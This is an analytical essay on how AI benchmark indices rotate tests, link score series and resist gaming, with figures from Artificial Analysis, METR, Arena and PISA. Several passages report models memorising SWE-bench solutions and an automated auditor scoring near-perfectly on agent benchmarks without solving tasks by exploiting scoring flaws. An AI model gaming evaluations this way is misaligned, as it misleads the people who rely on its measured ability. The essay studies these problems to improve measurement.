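A new basket can raise the scores of top models while lowering others. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 under v4.3 to 57 under v5, while GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, fell from at least 42 to 32. Two small updates between the versions may explain part of these changes, but most of the difference probably comes from the basket. Terminal-Bench-Science, a new set of scientific research tasks, has a weight of 15 percent. Astra scored 63 percent on it, which adds 9.5 points to its index score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the best open-weight models, scored 13 percent,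 which adds 2 points.

Such changes alter conclusions that readers care about. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 3 points behind the leader under v4.3 and is 12 points behind under v5, according to Artificial Analysis. It trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 25 points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by 31 on HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Those two tests account for almost 7 of the 12 points. Most of the increase in the gap came from changing the set of benchmarks, so a policymaker would be mistaken to read the October figure as a sudden loss of ground by open models.

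HLE-Diamond also tests image understanding, which the old component did not. The company had used only the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, but 272 of the 1,000 questions in the new version include an image. The company gives models that can't accept images only the text, but still grades them on all 1,000 questions. Because HLE-Diamond makes up 10 percent of the index, the image questions can lower such a model's index score by up to 2.7 points.

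### The published series and a linked one

The highest published score fell over the year even though the models improved. The last column of this table applies a multiplicative link at each change of basket. The link uses the highest score on each side of the January and June changes, Claude Opus 5's scores for the September change, and GPT-6 Astra's scores for the October change.

| Date | Version | Leading model | Published score | Linked score |
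|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | v3.0 | | 73 | 73 |
| January 2026 | v4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 51 | 73 |
| 10 June | v4.0 | Claude Fable 5 | about 65 | 93 |
| 16 June | v4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 93 |
| 6 August | v4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 98 |
| 7 September | v4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 101 |
| 27 October | v5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 103 |

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives the January value of 51. The linked series rises at every release of a stronger model, as it should, so its direction is believable. Its size is not believable, because the series passes 100, which no average of solve rates can do, and because the last link depends heavily on the model used to calculate it. The factor for the change to v5 is 0.93 with Astra but at least 1.3 with GLM-5.3.

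### Comparability within one version

When Artificial Analysis releases a new version of its index, it handles the change of basket mainly by rescoring current models on the new tests, so all the scores on its leaderboard come from the same basket. This suits buyers choosing among current models.

Updates to graders work the same way. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced three AI models that graded written answers with one newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and applied the change to all published results. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest rise was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. Both effects are small compared with the effect of changing the basket of benchmarks, but 2.7 points is more than the gap between many models ranked next to each other.

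The company had to make some of these grader changes. During v4.0, it replaced two Google models it used as graders because Google had withdrawn them. An index that relies on commercial models for grading can lose a grader at any time, even if it keeps its basket of benchmarks fixed. To play the customer in τ²-Bench, the company chose an open-weight model, partly so that the same version would stay available.

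Ratings from pairwise comparisons need different treatment, since they depend on which other models are in the pool. AA-Briefcase tests office work in projects that run over several weeks. Part of its result comes from AI judges who compare two models' files, and the company combines these judgements with pass-or-fail checks into an Elo rating, the type of rating used in chess. It then converts the rating to a score between 0 and 1:

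$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest rating, 1,812, which gives a score of 0.656. With a weight of 15 percent, the test adds 9.8 points to that model's index value. The company freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so if later comparisons would lower a rating from 1,700 to 1,660, the model's index value stays the same instead of dropping by 0.3 points.

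Freezing prevents small, confusing movements, but two models added months apart may have faced different opponents and different judges. For example, the company replaced its judges in September. It also reserves the right to change the formula's reference values as models approach the top of the range, so the scale is fixed only until the company decides it no longer separates models well.

Artificial Analysis re-anchored the ratings for GDPval-AA, its version of OpenAI's test of professional tasks, four times in 2026 and then removed the test from its index. In June it set human experts at 1000, and Claude Fable 5 had 1818. Under the ordinary Elo formula, an 818-point lead means winning about 99 percent of comparisons. When models win that often, comparing them with human work is almost useless for telling which of two leading models is better. The test's final version instead sets an AI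 model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600.

A model's reasoning effort must also stay the same when two versions of an index are linked. In v5, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest. This 23-point range is larger than the effect of any basket change the company made in 2026, so a link based on different settings would be unreliable.

### When to make the change

Artificial Analysis also controls the timing of its updates. It had been preparing v5 for months, and in September it explained that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent major launches. It had good reason to wait, because if a new model and a new basket of benchmarks arrive together, readers can't easily tell which of them moved the score.

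The pause ended on 4 September, when the company released v4.2, a day after publishing its first results for GPT-6 Astra. It released v4.3 on 7 September, according to the changelog in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*. Anyone comparing Astra with its predecessor that week could have used any of three versions of the index.

The choice of version affected the result. Under v4.2, Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra, and Astra was 4 points above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under v4.3, Fable 5.1 and Astra were level at 53, and Astra was 6 points above Sol. The new Terminal-Bench explains much of this change. Artificial Analysis reports that Astra beat Sol on it by 19.2 percentage points and Fable 5.1 by 7.1. At a weight of 10 percent, the lead over Sol is worth 1.9 index points. Nothing suggests that Artificial Analysis chose the tests or the date to favour OpenAI,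 and it presented both updates as early parts of v5. Still, a builder that chooses when to update its index can decide which model leads the ranking in the week when most people look at it.

### A separate series for progress

When index builders recompute scores only for current models, the new series omits older ones. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, used the Intelligence Index for its history of frontier models until November 2026. It then switched to Epoch AI's index because only the newest models had been rescored for v5 of the Intelligence Index, so Globaia could no longer use it to chart the period from 2023.

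Cost is one reason for the company not to rescore every model. Running Astra cost an average of $3.26 per index task under v4.3 and $6.24 under v5. Running a three-year-old model on long, expensive agent tasks would reveal little, because it would fail nearly all of them.

Artificial Analysis released a second index, the Progress Index, together with v5. It uses item response theory to put models released years apart on one scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index to chart capability over time, and still uses the Intelligence Index to compare today's leading models. The self-published replay on a frozen scale, done outside the company, had already applied the same idea to Artificial Analysis' data. Keeping the ranking and the trend separate is sensible, since only the trend needs a stable scale.

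Joint estimation still revises past values, as Epoch's index shows. Globaia puts GPT-4 at 122, about 4 points lower than in Epoch's data of 1 September, which roughly doubles the model's distance below the anchor at 130. This revision is nearly twice as large as any in the earlier comparison of Epoch's fits. New data may be the cause, since Globaia now counts more than fifty benchmarks in the index, up from 41.

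### METR's longer tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but the tasks used to estimate it can still become too easy. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to determine the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 percent, so the estimate becomes an extrapolation.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. It also moved to new testing software. METR re-estimated models on the larger suite instead of applying a link factor, so old values changed. Estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, and the horizon's doubling time after 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131.

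For the same models, the revision shortens the doubling time from 165 to 131 days, which raises the horizon's yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The larger suite probably gives the better estimate for recent models, because it contains more tasks that they fail. Early models would fail the added long tasks anyway, so those tasks contribute little to their estimates, and any change comes more from the rest of the suite and the new software.

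The extra room was gone by April 2026, when the best estimate was about 17 hours. Globaia reports METR's warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR kept publishing the numbers and marked the range where they are unreliable. That is better than removing the newest models from a measure that people use to follow trends, but readers who copy the figure into a chart can easily leave out the warning.

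Adding tasks of a known length has an advantage over swapping benchmarks. METR measures old and new tasks in the same unit, hours of human work, so it doesn't need to decide how much a gain on the new tasks is worth in terms of the old ones. The equivalent for an index of solve rates would be to keep the questions in an existing test, add harder ones, and estimate ability from both.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

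In June 2024, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, replaced all six tests in its Open LLM Leaderboard at once. Scores had bunched near the top, and some models showed signs of contamination. The leaderboard ranked open models by their average score on the tests, which had included MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. The new tests included MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the hardest problems from MATH.

It also changed the scale. If $g$ is the score that random guessing would give and $s$ is the model's raw score, the new score is

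$$100 \times \frac{s - g}{100 - g}$$

Adjusting scores to remove the credit for guessing turns a raw 40 percent into 20 on GPQA, which has four answer options, and 33 on MMLU-Pro, which has ten. The adjustment also makes old and new averages not comparable, even for a test that stays in the index.

Hugging Face started a new leaderboard and kept the old one as an archive, without presenting the two as a single series. The new leaderboard was plainly a different measure, so nobody could mistake its lower scores for a decline. But every model needed a new evaluation, and Hugging Face let users vote on which to test first. It closed the new leaderboard in March 2025 because the maintainers thought that its tests were becoming obsolete and that a ranking based on them might push developers in unhelpful directions.

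Barr's protocol doesn't include the option of closing an index. Closing one makes sense when the models that matter have moved to skills the index was never built to measure, because replacing its benchmarks one after another would then preserve only its name.

### What builders take from a formal protocol

These three builders share the basic premise of Barr's protocol, which is to remove or supplement tests once the leading models score near the maximum, and to publish the changes. They differ from it in most details, and none of them waits for an annual review or an average score of 90 percent. Artificial Analysis acted when it judged that tests no longer separated the models well, METR when it had too few long tasks, and Hugging Face when scores bunched together and it suspected contamination.

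The replacements are also closer to the old tests than Barr's out-of-distribution rule would allow. Artificial Analysis replaced one Terminal-Bench with the next at the same weight, CritPt with CritPt v2 and Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond. Using similar tests keeps the meaning of each component more consistent. But the company changed the weights of its categories in v4.1, v4.2 and v5. Coding, for instance, fell from 24 to 20 percent of the index between v4.1 and v4.2, then rose to 25 percent in v5.

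Independent validation of v5 is uneven. AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge and false claims, make up 30 percent of the index, and Artificial Analysis wrote and grades both. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built FrontierCode, which makes up another 15 percent. Artificial Analysis runs models on outside tests itself under uniform conditions, which removes the selective reporting that affects indices built from published results. However, its growing use of private tests makes it harder for others to reproduce its results.

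The data for a link under the overlap rule exist even where nobody publishes the link. Artificial Analysis's announcements show that it tested leading models on both the old and the new basket at nearly every join. It could add a table to each announcement with the scores of a fixed group of models on both baskets and the top five scores on the outgoing test. That would take little extra testing, and it would let readers check both the decision to retire a test and its effect on the series.

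## Does changing the benchmarks stop developers from optimising for them?

Changing the benchmarks blocks only some of the ways to raise a score without raising ability. A new test makes memorised answers useless, but a developer can still practise for it, try ten variants of a model and publish the best result, or benefit from a scoring flaw that the old and new tests share. An inflated score looks the same in each case, and Ulurmak and Kurban warn that a symptom alone can't establish which form of Goodhart's law applies. Each cause needs a different remedy.

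| How the score rises | Does a new public test help? | Do private items help? | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items | Until its items leak too | Yes | Private items, replaced regularly |
| Training on similar tasks | Only if the tasks differ in kind | Little | Rotation to a different kind of task |
| Publishing the best of many variants | No | Little | Retesting the released model on fresh items |
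| Shortcuts in the scoring protocol | Only if the flaw goes too | Little | Better scoring and isolation |

### Leaked items and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified had both leaked items and bad scoring. In each of its 500 tasks, a model receives a problem report from a public software project and has to change the code, and hidden tests check the change. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on it.

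OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent). The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that gives the function another name fails. Other tests check for features that were not in the description.

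If those 82 tasks were impossible, a model could honestly solve at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6 percent, which is less than 3 points above the best score at the time. Yet Paul's comparison of old and new tests includes a score of 93.9 percent on the same benchmark. To reach that, a model must solve more than 50 of the 82 faulty tasks. Either many of them were hard but possible, or the model knew things the descriptions leave out.

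There is good evidence that models did know such things. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points. In one, its reasoning referred to a later version of the software and to the parameter that the hidden tests required but the task didn't mention. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some original solutions, and Google's model did so for one task from its ID number alone. This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points the exposure added, because OpenAI published examples instead of a rate, and a model that recites a solution under questioning may not use it in an ordinary test.

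The two defects made each other worse, because a faulty test fails a capable model that has never seen the original solution and passes one that has memorised it. Near the ceiling, higher scores therefore increasingly reflect memorisation. New tasks would fix the exposure for a while, but scores would stall again if the tests were equally narrow. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning found rarer and milder signs of exposure. OpenAI is not a neutral judge of the replacement, because it built the retired benchmark and its models compete on both, but anyone can check the faulty tasks it published.

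### Training on similar tasks

A developer can also raise a model's score by training it on the kind of task a benchmark uses. The clearest experiment concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on a fixed budget and raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70 percent. The win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts in the style of the site, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but performance on other tasks improved little.

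Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 items and an AI judge, so the result may not hold for live human votes. This is a fair objection to the claim about Arena, but most composite indices consist of fixed test sets, often with AI judges, so the experiment closely resembles their conditions. Some of the gain may come from near-duplicates, since ArenaHard's prompts resemble the training data by design.

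Practising for a benchmark can make a model more useful. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, the site's operators wrote that if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing". Their argument is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot. But the gain is misleading when an index counts it as general ability, and switching to a different kind of task would expose the difference.

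Keeping questions private does little to stop developers from practising for a benchmark if they know what the questions look like. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and calibrated the sample so that models perform similarly on the public and private questions. The sample lets outsiders see what the test measures, but it also gives developers representative questions to practise on.

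### Publishing the best of many variants

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each with a true solve rate of 70 percent, and each measured score has a standard error of 1 point. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the developer can publish about 71.5 percent. With 27 variants the figure is about 72 percent, and with 50 it is 72.2 percent. A new benchmark doesn't prevent this, because chance raises the highest score there too. Keeping the tasks secret doesn't prevent it either if the developer sees the scores. Retesting the winning variant on fresh tasks does help, because its expected score is 70 percent again.

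Real variants also differ in ability. If their true solve rates vary by 1 point as well, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 2.2 points above average, and half of that lead will reflect greater ability. Developers ought to release their best variant, but its published score is inflated by the half of the lead that comes from luck.

A composite index reduces the gain from picking the luckiest variant of a model if all the model's scores must come from the same variant. With nine equally weighted benchmarks and independent errors of 1 point on each, the index has an error of a third of a point, and choosing the best of ten variants adds 0.5 points. But if the builder takes the highest published score on each benchmark, and those scores come from different variants, the gain is the full 1.5 points, as on a single benchmark. Barr's index of records is exposed to this larger gain.

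Singh and colleagues studied how often this happens on Arena, using data on 2 million votes and 243 models. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in one month before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck, they entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

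Arena replied that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes only the best result exploits this noise. Margins of about 22 points in either direction imply a standard error of about 11, so the best of 27 equally good variants would typically be rated about 22 points too high.

The size of the effect is harder to settle. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena points out that such figures depend on the spread of scores that the researchers chose. Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and a calculation from the number of votes alone gives about 14. The experiment with identical copies is therefore good evidence that the problem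 exists, but the simulated gains are poor evidence of how large it is. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Arena also argues that the advantage fades as new votes arrive. If a rating starts 11 points too high on 3,000 votes, 3,000 fresh votes of equal weight cut the excess to 5.5 points. Under the policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena now marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. All developers may still test several variants privately, and Arena shares conversation data from those tests with them. The policy therefore addresses lucky scores but still lets developers gain extra practice material. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three in their experiments, their share of the collected prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

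A developer may also enter a variant that differs from the product it releases. Meta entered Arena's rankings with a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's complaint that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena then added the public version to the site. For early releases, it now requires written confirmation that the tested and released models are identical.

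An index of fixed benchmarks receives no new votes that could correct a lucky score. Its builder can instead test only the released model and keep some tasks in reserve, using those tasks to test the model again whenever its developer has had access to earlier scores.

### Shortcuts in the scoring protocol

New or secret tasks can contain the same shortcuts as old ones. Shao and colleagues describe a test in which a program had to work out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The test generated its problems automatically but always listed causes before their effects. A method that used this order scored 0.639 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.018 without it. New problems from the same generator would have had the same flaw, but shuffling the variables removes it.

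Their audit found misleading scores in 0 to 67 percent of the records, depending on the benchmark. These rates are a poor guide to which benchmarks to drop. For five of the groups, the researchers had picked out suspicious records in advance. The 67 percent for Frontier Science covers only attempts that passed, and the share of all 960 attempts is about 34 percent. The AI judge also found only 29 of the 38 cases that people had identified, so the true rate may be higher. Tencent's own internal test suites had some of the lowest rates, at 0 to 1 percent. They may be well designed, but outsiders can't examine them to check.

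Better scoring can remove much of the problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor that obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. On four benchmarks with a sound basic design, repeated repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100 percent to under 10. The same system looked for the flaws and tested the repairs, so that figure excludes any flaws it couldn't find. A stronger agent may still find them, which is why Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit after any change to the tasks, the agents or the scoring. An index builder should therefore audit both the retained benchmarks and the new ones.

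### Do private test sets help?

Artificial Analysis now relies mainly on private test material to stop developers from optimising for its index. On 4 September 2026, it doubled the weight of this material from 20 to 40 percent "to prevent gaming". It raised the weight to 45 percent three days later, according to the company's announcement as reposted by the newsletter The Code, and to 60 percent in October. If memorised answers add 7 points to every public benchmark score and nothing to the private ones, these changes cut the inflation of the index from 5.6 points to 4.2, then 3.9 and finally 2.8.

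The 40 percent included the physics test CritPt, of which only the solutions were private. Hidden solutions stop a model from memorising an answer key, but developers can still study the questions and solve them. Even fully private questions have to be sent to the model being tested. Singh and colleagues note that developers who serve their models through their own systems receive all the prompts that Arena's users send to those models. The developer of a closed model also receives the questions when an index builder tests it, so the protection depends on the developer not keeping or using them.

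This strategy can be compatible with the finding by Akhtar and colleagues that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, though they had only four private ones to study. Suppose two versions of a test are equally hard, one public and one private, and models have memorised a fifth of the public answers. A model that can solve 40 percent of the questions without memorised answers scores 40 on the private version and 52 on the public one, so secrecy removes 12 points of inflation. If ability then grows by 1.2 log-odds units a year, the public version reaches 90 percent after about 23.5 months and the private version after 26. Secrecy delays saturation by less than three months because most of the rise in scores comes from real progress.

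Private tests are therefore worth having for accuracy, but a builder still needs to find replacements. Akhtar and colleagues suggest rotating hidden subsets, which would also let the builder estimate the effect of leaks by comparing scores on used and unused questions. With 500 questions in each subset and scores near 80 percent, the difference for one model has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a builder would need several models or larger subsets to measure a small effect.

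Data from Artificial Analysis provide a weak test of how much public questions had inflated scores. In October it removed public and saturated questions from AA-Omniscience, corrected others and added new ones. Index scores on the benchmark fell by 2 points on average, with a median fall of 0.6. Public questions had probably not raised most scores by much, although the new questions could have been easier and hidden part of the effect.

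### How much notice should developers get?

Once developers know the next benchmark, they can prepare for it. Barr named two successors in advance, and OpenAI showed developers which software test would matter next by recommending SWE-bench Pro. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that the field has "a much clearer playbook" for it than for creating meaningful benchmarks.

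Advance notice of a new benchmark affects a ranking and a trend differently. In the earlier linking example, the best model scored 20 on the new benchmark, and the link factor was 1.6. Suppose targeted practice raises that score to 32 without otherwise improving the model. If the practice happens after the link, the index rises from 64 to 70.4, and readers see progress that didn't happen. If it happens before the overlap, the new basket starts at 44 instead of 40, the link factor is 1.45 and the index stays at 64. Early notice can therefore keep the effect of practice out of the trend, although the new benchmark loses 12 points of headroom. It also makes the ranking less fair if only some developers prepare.

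A surprise change prevents developers from training for a new test before the first results, but it invites charges of favouritism. Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's private coding test, to its index on the day the test launched, which left no time for developers to train for the new version or for outsiders to examine it. The same update left open-weight models much further behind the leader, so developers whose models fell behind had reason to ask how Artificial Analysis had chosen the tests.

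Such questions are harder to answer when index builders do business with the companies they rank. According to Contrary Research, Arena began as a project by UC Berkeley researchers. By October 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) was explaining a scoring change to "the community and our customers". An organisation that earns money from the developers it ranks has an incentive to keep them satisfied, even if none of them asks for favourable treatment.

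The choice of judges can also favour some developers. AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of office work, uses panels of three AI judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with one drawn for each decision. This limits the influence of any one company. But if each judge overrated its own company's models by 6 points, those three companies would gain 2 points each on average, while other developers, such as Meta and DeepSeek, would gain nothing.

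Fixed rules protect best against favouritism. Under Barr's 90 percent trigger, an index builder can't quietly keep a test that suits a favoured company. Developers can still game the rule by releasing a minor variant to push the top-five average over the threshold, or by withholding a score to keep the average below it. A fixed trigger can also miss tests that should be retired for other reasons. For example, the evidence for retiring SWE-bench Verified came from an audit when the best score was 80.9 percent, too low to set off the trigger.

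Discretion allows a quick response to such evidence but makes it hard to tell a good decision from a convenient one. For example, Singh and colleagues found that 205 of Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while Arena officially listed 47 models as retired. Arena now publishes a list of all retired models, so outsiders can check its decisions afterwards but not influence them.

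A published notice period lies between the two, and its effect depends on what the builder announces. In early September, Artificial Analysis said that the private share of its index would rise further in v5, and the share rose 53 days later. Developers learned the direction of the change but not the tasks. A builder could also announce the date, the retirement criteria, the category weights and the linking rule, while keeping the new tasks secret until the overlap measurements are complete.

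The builder would still need to prove that it chose the tasks before seeing the results. It could deposit the new basket with an outside auditor or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents but would no longer match if someone changed them. If Artificial Analysis had published a hash of each new basket before it tested GPT-6 Astra, it could have changed its index twice in the following week and still shown that neither basket was a response to Astra's scores.

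## How much error do the links add, and can it look like faster progress?

Joining two tests adds some uncertainty to comparisons across the join, even if the builder has no favourites and uses a sound linking rule. Psychometricians call this linking error. The best-known measurements of it come from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science.

### Linking error in school tests

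PISA repeats some questions from one round to the next and uses them to put both rounds on one scale. If students do better on the shared questions, the calculation counts this as a gain in ability. But the questions don't all shift by the same amount. One may have become easier because schools now teach its topic, and another harder because its setting has dated, so a different selection of shared questions would have produced a different gain. Until 2012, PISA estimated the linking error from this spread. In simplified form, if $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the shifts in difficulty and $J$ is the number of shared questions,

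$$LE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{J}} .$$

If the shifts have a standard deviation of 20 points on PISA's scale and there are 25 shared questions, the linking error is 4 points. Sharing more questions reduces this error, but testing more students doesn't. *Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS* reports that TIMSS, a similar assessment, used 126 of the same eighth-grade mathematics questions in 2007 and 2011. With the same standard deviation, its linking error would be 1.8 points.

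Since 2015, PISA has used a different method, which recalculates the countries' earlier averages with the question difficulties from the new round. The linking error is the spread of the differences between the recalculated and original averages. According to *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024), this measure captures other kinds of uncertainty and model error than the old one, and is not a generalisation of it. *PISA 2018 Results* (OECD, 2019) put the linking error for reading between 2015 and 2018 at 3.93 points.

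The OECD, which runs PISA, includes this error when it tests whether a country's change is statistically significant:

$$SE_{\text{change}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2 + LE^2}$$

Suppose a country's reading average rises by 8 points between two test rounds, and each average has a sampling error of 2.5. If the linking error is left out, the change has a standard error of 3.5 and looks real. Including it raises the standard error to 5.3, and the rise could easily be due to chance. Comparisons between countries tested in the same round don't need the linking error. The OECD also warns that a new test framework can shift the emphasis of the test, so that part of a trend reflects the change in content.

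### How the error accumulates

PISA's newer method can be applied to AI indices, with models in place of countries. In the earlier comparison of Epoch AI's fits, the changes in the five models' values had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The sample is very small and that revision was not a single clean rotation, but 1.5 points is a reasonable working figure.

If each rotation adds an independent error of $\sigma$ points, the errors partly cancel, and after $k$ rotations the total is $\sigma\sqrt{k}$. If all the replacements lean the same way, nothing cancels and the total is $k\sigma$. Real rotations probably lie somewhere between these cases. With a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors, the total is

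$$\sigma\sqrt{k\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]} .$$

| Rotations | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.3 | All in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 13.5 |

The linking errors quite likely run in the same direction. Index builders look for tests that matter to customers, and developers train their models on the same kinds of work, so successive replacements may favour the skills that are improving fastest.

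Independent linking errors have little effect on a long-term trend. With one rotation a year, nine years of links add 4.5 points of uncertainty to the total gain, but only half a point to the average annual gain. A constant upward bias of 1.5 points per rotation adds 1.5 points to every year's gain. This makes progress look faster, but progress appears to accelerate only if rotations become more frequent. Artificial Analysis, which changed its basket of benchmarks five times in ten months, would be an example of this if it published a linked series.

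### How a join can imitate a change of pace

Random error is most misleading in the first few months after a join, which is when someone watching for an early sign of acceleration will look. Suppose an index really rises by 14 points a year, and a faulty link adds 1.5 points. From just before the join to a year after it, the measured rate is 15.5 points a year, 1.1 times the true rate. If the period ends only three months after the join, the measured rate is 20 points a year, 1.4 times the true rate.

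A new basket's score can also rise faster than the old one's for the same gain in ability. When a benchmark's solve rate is near $p$, one unit of ability raises its score by about $100\,\alpha\,p(1-p)$ percentage points, where $\alpha$ is the slope of its curve. Suppose ability rises by one unit a month and both the old and the new benchmark have a slope of 0.1. The old benchmark, at 90 percent, gains 0.9 points a month, while its replacement, at 50 percent, gains 2.5. With an additive link, the index seems to speed up 2.8-fold at the join. A multiplicative link scales the new scores by 90/50, or 1.8, which raises the gain to 4.5 points a month and the apparent speed-up to fivefold. If the new benchmark's slope is 0.2 instead, both apparent speed-ups double.

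The old benchmark did not register some of the earlier progress, so the higher rate under the additive link may be a fair measure of the progress the new benchmark can detect. The difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show that AI progress has accelerated.

Estimating ability and difficulty together should correct for steeper benchmarks, since the fit includes each benchmark's slope. But a new benchmark has few scores, so its estimated slope may be far off. If models gain 1.5 log-odds units on a benchmark whose true slope is 0.2, their ability has risen by 7.5 points. If the slope is estimated at 0.15 instead, the estimated gain is 10 points, and steady progress appears to have sped up by a third.

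### Checks on a suspected acceleration

The most useful check is to fit the trend with and without the new benchmarks. A real acceleration should also appear on tests that were in the basket both before and after the link, provided scores on them still have room to rise. If it appears only when the new tests are included, the builder can't yet tell whether progress has sped up or the measure has changed.

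The builder should also compute the link from different sets of models to see how much the result depends on which ones are used. When Artificial Analysis moved from v4.0 to v4.1, the link factors averaged 1.09 for the three leading models and 1.23 for the other four. A v4.1 score of 60 would convert to 65 on the v4.0 scale with the leaders' factor and 74 with the others'. The leaders' factor is the right one for a frontier series.

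Dropping one benchmark at a time shows whether the trend depends on a single test. Suppose five benchmarks together give a slope of 14 points a year, and leaving out each in turn gives 13, 14, 14, 15 and 9. The jackknife, a standard way to turn such results into an error, multiplies the sum of squared deviations from their mean by $(n-1)/n$ and takes the square root:

$$SE = \sqrt{\tfrac{4}{5}\,(0 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 16)} \approx 4.2$$

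Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the last benchmark, so the builder should examine it closely. Removing one benchmark at a time won't reveal a bias that several share, because the others still have it. The builder therefore has to remove related benchmarks, such as several coding tests, together.

Marking each join on the chart also helps, because a bend that starts at a join is more suspect than one that starts a year away from any join.

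### Testing for acceleration

Ho and colleagues tried an acceleration test on simulated data. They generated models whose ability suddenly began to rise two, four or eight times as fast, while the difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising steadily. They then estimated ability from the simulated scores alone and fitted two straight lines to the frontier, using the data to determine where the lines met. They counted the result as an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one passed a set threshold.

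With moderate noise, the test detected a doubling within two to three months when all the models accelerated. Larger accelerations made little difference to the delay, but raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

The test also gave many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If there is a one-in-five chance beforehand that progress has really accelerated, and the test never misses a real case, an alarm raises that chance only to about 40 percent. Ho and colleagues recommend the test as a prompt for further investigation, and its accuracy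 justifies little more than that.

The simulations are also easier than reality because benchmark difficulty rises along a straight line. They don't test what happens when a builder replaces several benchmarks at once with ones that favour the newest models' strengths. Ho and colleagues also point out that real accelerations may be gradual, whereas the test for acceleration looks for a single break.

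On real data, the test found a break in April 2024. Frontier ability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after, or roughly 8 and 16 points a year on the published index. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the researchers' threshold of 2. As supporting evidence, they cite the METR time horizon, whose growth may have sped up 1.75-fold in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that acceleration at only 40 percent and dated it to October 2024. So two reasonable analyses of the same measure can differ by about as much as the change an index builder would want to detect.

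Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a stricter test. It takes the data up to a given point and fits eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then checks how well each curve predicts the next six months, adds one more observation and repeats the process. It also prepares the data in four ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress, and leaves out observations to see whether the best curve changes.

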